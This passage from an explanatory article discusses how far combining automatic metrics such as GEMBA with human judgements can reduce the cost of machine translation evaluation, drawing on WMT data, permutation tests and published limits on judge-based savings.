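The best metric saved between 9% and 19%, which corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.43. At the average of 13%, a WMT campaign of 2,700 hours would save about 350 hours, or £14,000 at the illustrative rate of £40 an hour. This is worthwhile because WMT already runs many of these metrics, but it is much less than the 49% that a correlation of 0.7 would save.

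A reference-based metric needs a reference translation for every extra text, and paying translators to write hundreds more could cost more than the method saves. The savings in the second column are therefore the realistic ones for many organisers, including those of the WMT language pairs that no longer have human references.

The savings in the table are theoretical, so Gao and colleagues also counted how many human judgements each metric saved when the target was 80% power. The metrics with the largest theoretical savings generally saved the most judgements, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.99 across the six datasets.

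A metric can rank systems very well and still save few human judgements. On the Japanese–English data, the average scores from GEMBA, which prompts a language model to find errors, had a correlation of 0.985 with the systems' average human scores, but GEMBA would have saved only 6% of the judgements. To save judgements, a metric has to agree with people about which texts show a large gap between two systems and which show a small one. This is much harder than ranking the systems.

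An organiser should not drop the human scores altogether. Confidence intervals from GEMBA alone were very narrow because it had scored so many texts, but they contained the true gap only about 30% of the time instead of the intended 95%. When Gao and colleagues combined GEMBA with human scores, the intervals contained the true gap close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human scores alone.

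### Small samples and shared texts

With very few human judgements, the combined method can make an organiser too confident. The best λ depends on a correlation that the organiser must estimate from the judged texts, and 20 texts are too few to estimate it well. When Gao and colleagues simulated two equally good systems with 20 judged texts, a standard test at the 5% level wrongly found a difference in up to 12% of trials.

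A permutation test stayed close to 5%. It repeatedly reverses the sign of both h and m for a random selection of texts, recalculates the estimate, and counts how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the observed one. It detects slightly fewer real differences but is safer for a small evaluation.

Having people judge both systems on the same texts also reduces the number of judgements needed. In these data, using different texts for each system would have raised the variance of the human-only estimate by 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset. For English–Russian, where the increase was largest, the organiser would have needed 2.8 times as many judgements for the same precision. Using the same texts costs nothing extra and, on most of these datasets, saves far more judgements than the best metric does, so an organiser should do this before considering the combined method.

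### Limits on the saving

The savings are modest partly because human scores are noisy. In the WMT 2021 crowd scores, only about 23% of the variance reflected real differences in quality. If the same were true of the gaps between two systems' human scores, even a metric that measured quality perfectly would have a squared correlation of only 0.23 with those gaps, and would save only 23% of the judgements. More careful annotators would help in two ways, since each of their judgements is more informative and a good metric can predict it better.

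Savings on summaries have also been small. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, similarly combined human and automatic scores and reduced costs by only 7% to 13% for summaries and answers to open questions. They attributed the small savings to both the metrics and how the task was presented to annotators. Metrics are much stronger now than in 2018, but the best ones in Gao and colleagues' translation data saved only slightly more.

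In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, as is common, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of correct labels needed by more than half.

For example, suppose a model answers 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. The judge marks each answer by comparing it with its own, which is also correct 90% of the time, and the two never make a mistake on the same question. The judge rejects the 10% of answers that are wrong and another 10% that are right, so half of its rejections are false. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 0.44, so using the judge saves 44% of the labels. If the two sometimes make the same mistake, the judge accepts those wrong answers and saves fewer labels.

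The ceiling does not apply when the judge is more accurate than the model. With a judge that is right 98% of the time, the saving in this example rises to 81%. A company could therefore save a great deal by using a much stronger model to test a small, cheap one, but a laboratory testing its best model could not. The proof does not set an exact limit for translation scores, because translation quality is a matter of degree, but the savings on WMT's data were still well below half.

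### Using both methods together

An organiser could combine dynamic sampling with automatic scores, but should then keep the texts in random order, because Gao and colleagues' method assumes that the judged texts are typical of the unjudged ones. If annotators start with the hardest texts, and the metric misses more of system A's errors in hard texts than in easy ones, the correction will be wrong for the rest. Random order loses little, because 1/rank sampling achieved most of its improvement with it.

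Neither study tested the combination. In principle, the metric could restore some of the precision lost for weak systems, which have few human scores and many unjudged texts, but the gain would be slight. With a saving of 15%, the 31 judgements of the last-placed system in the earlier example would give the precision of about 36.
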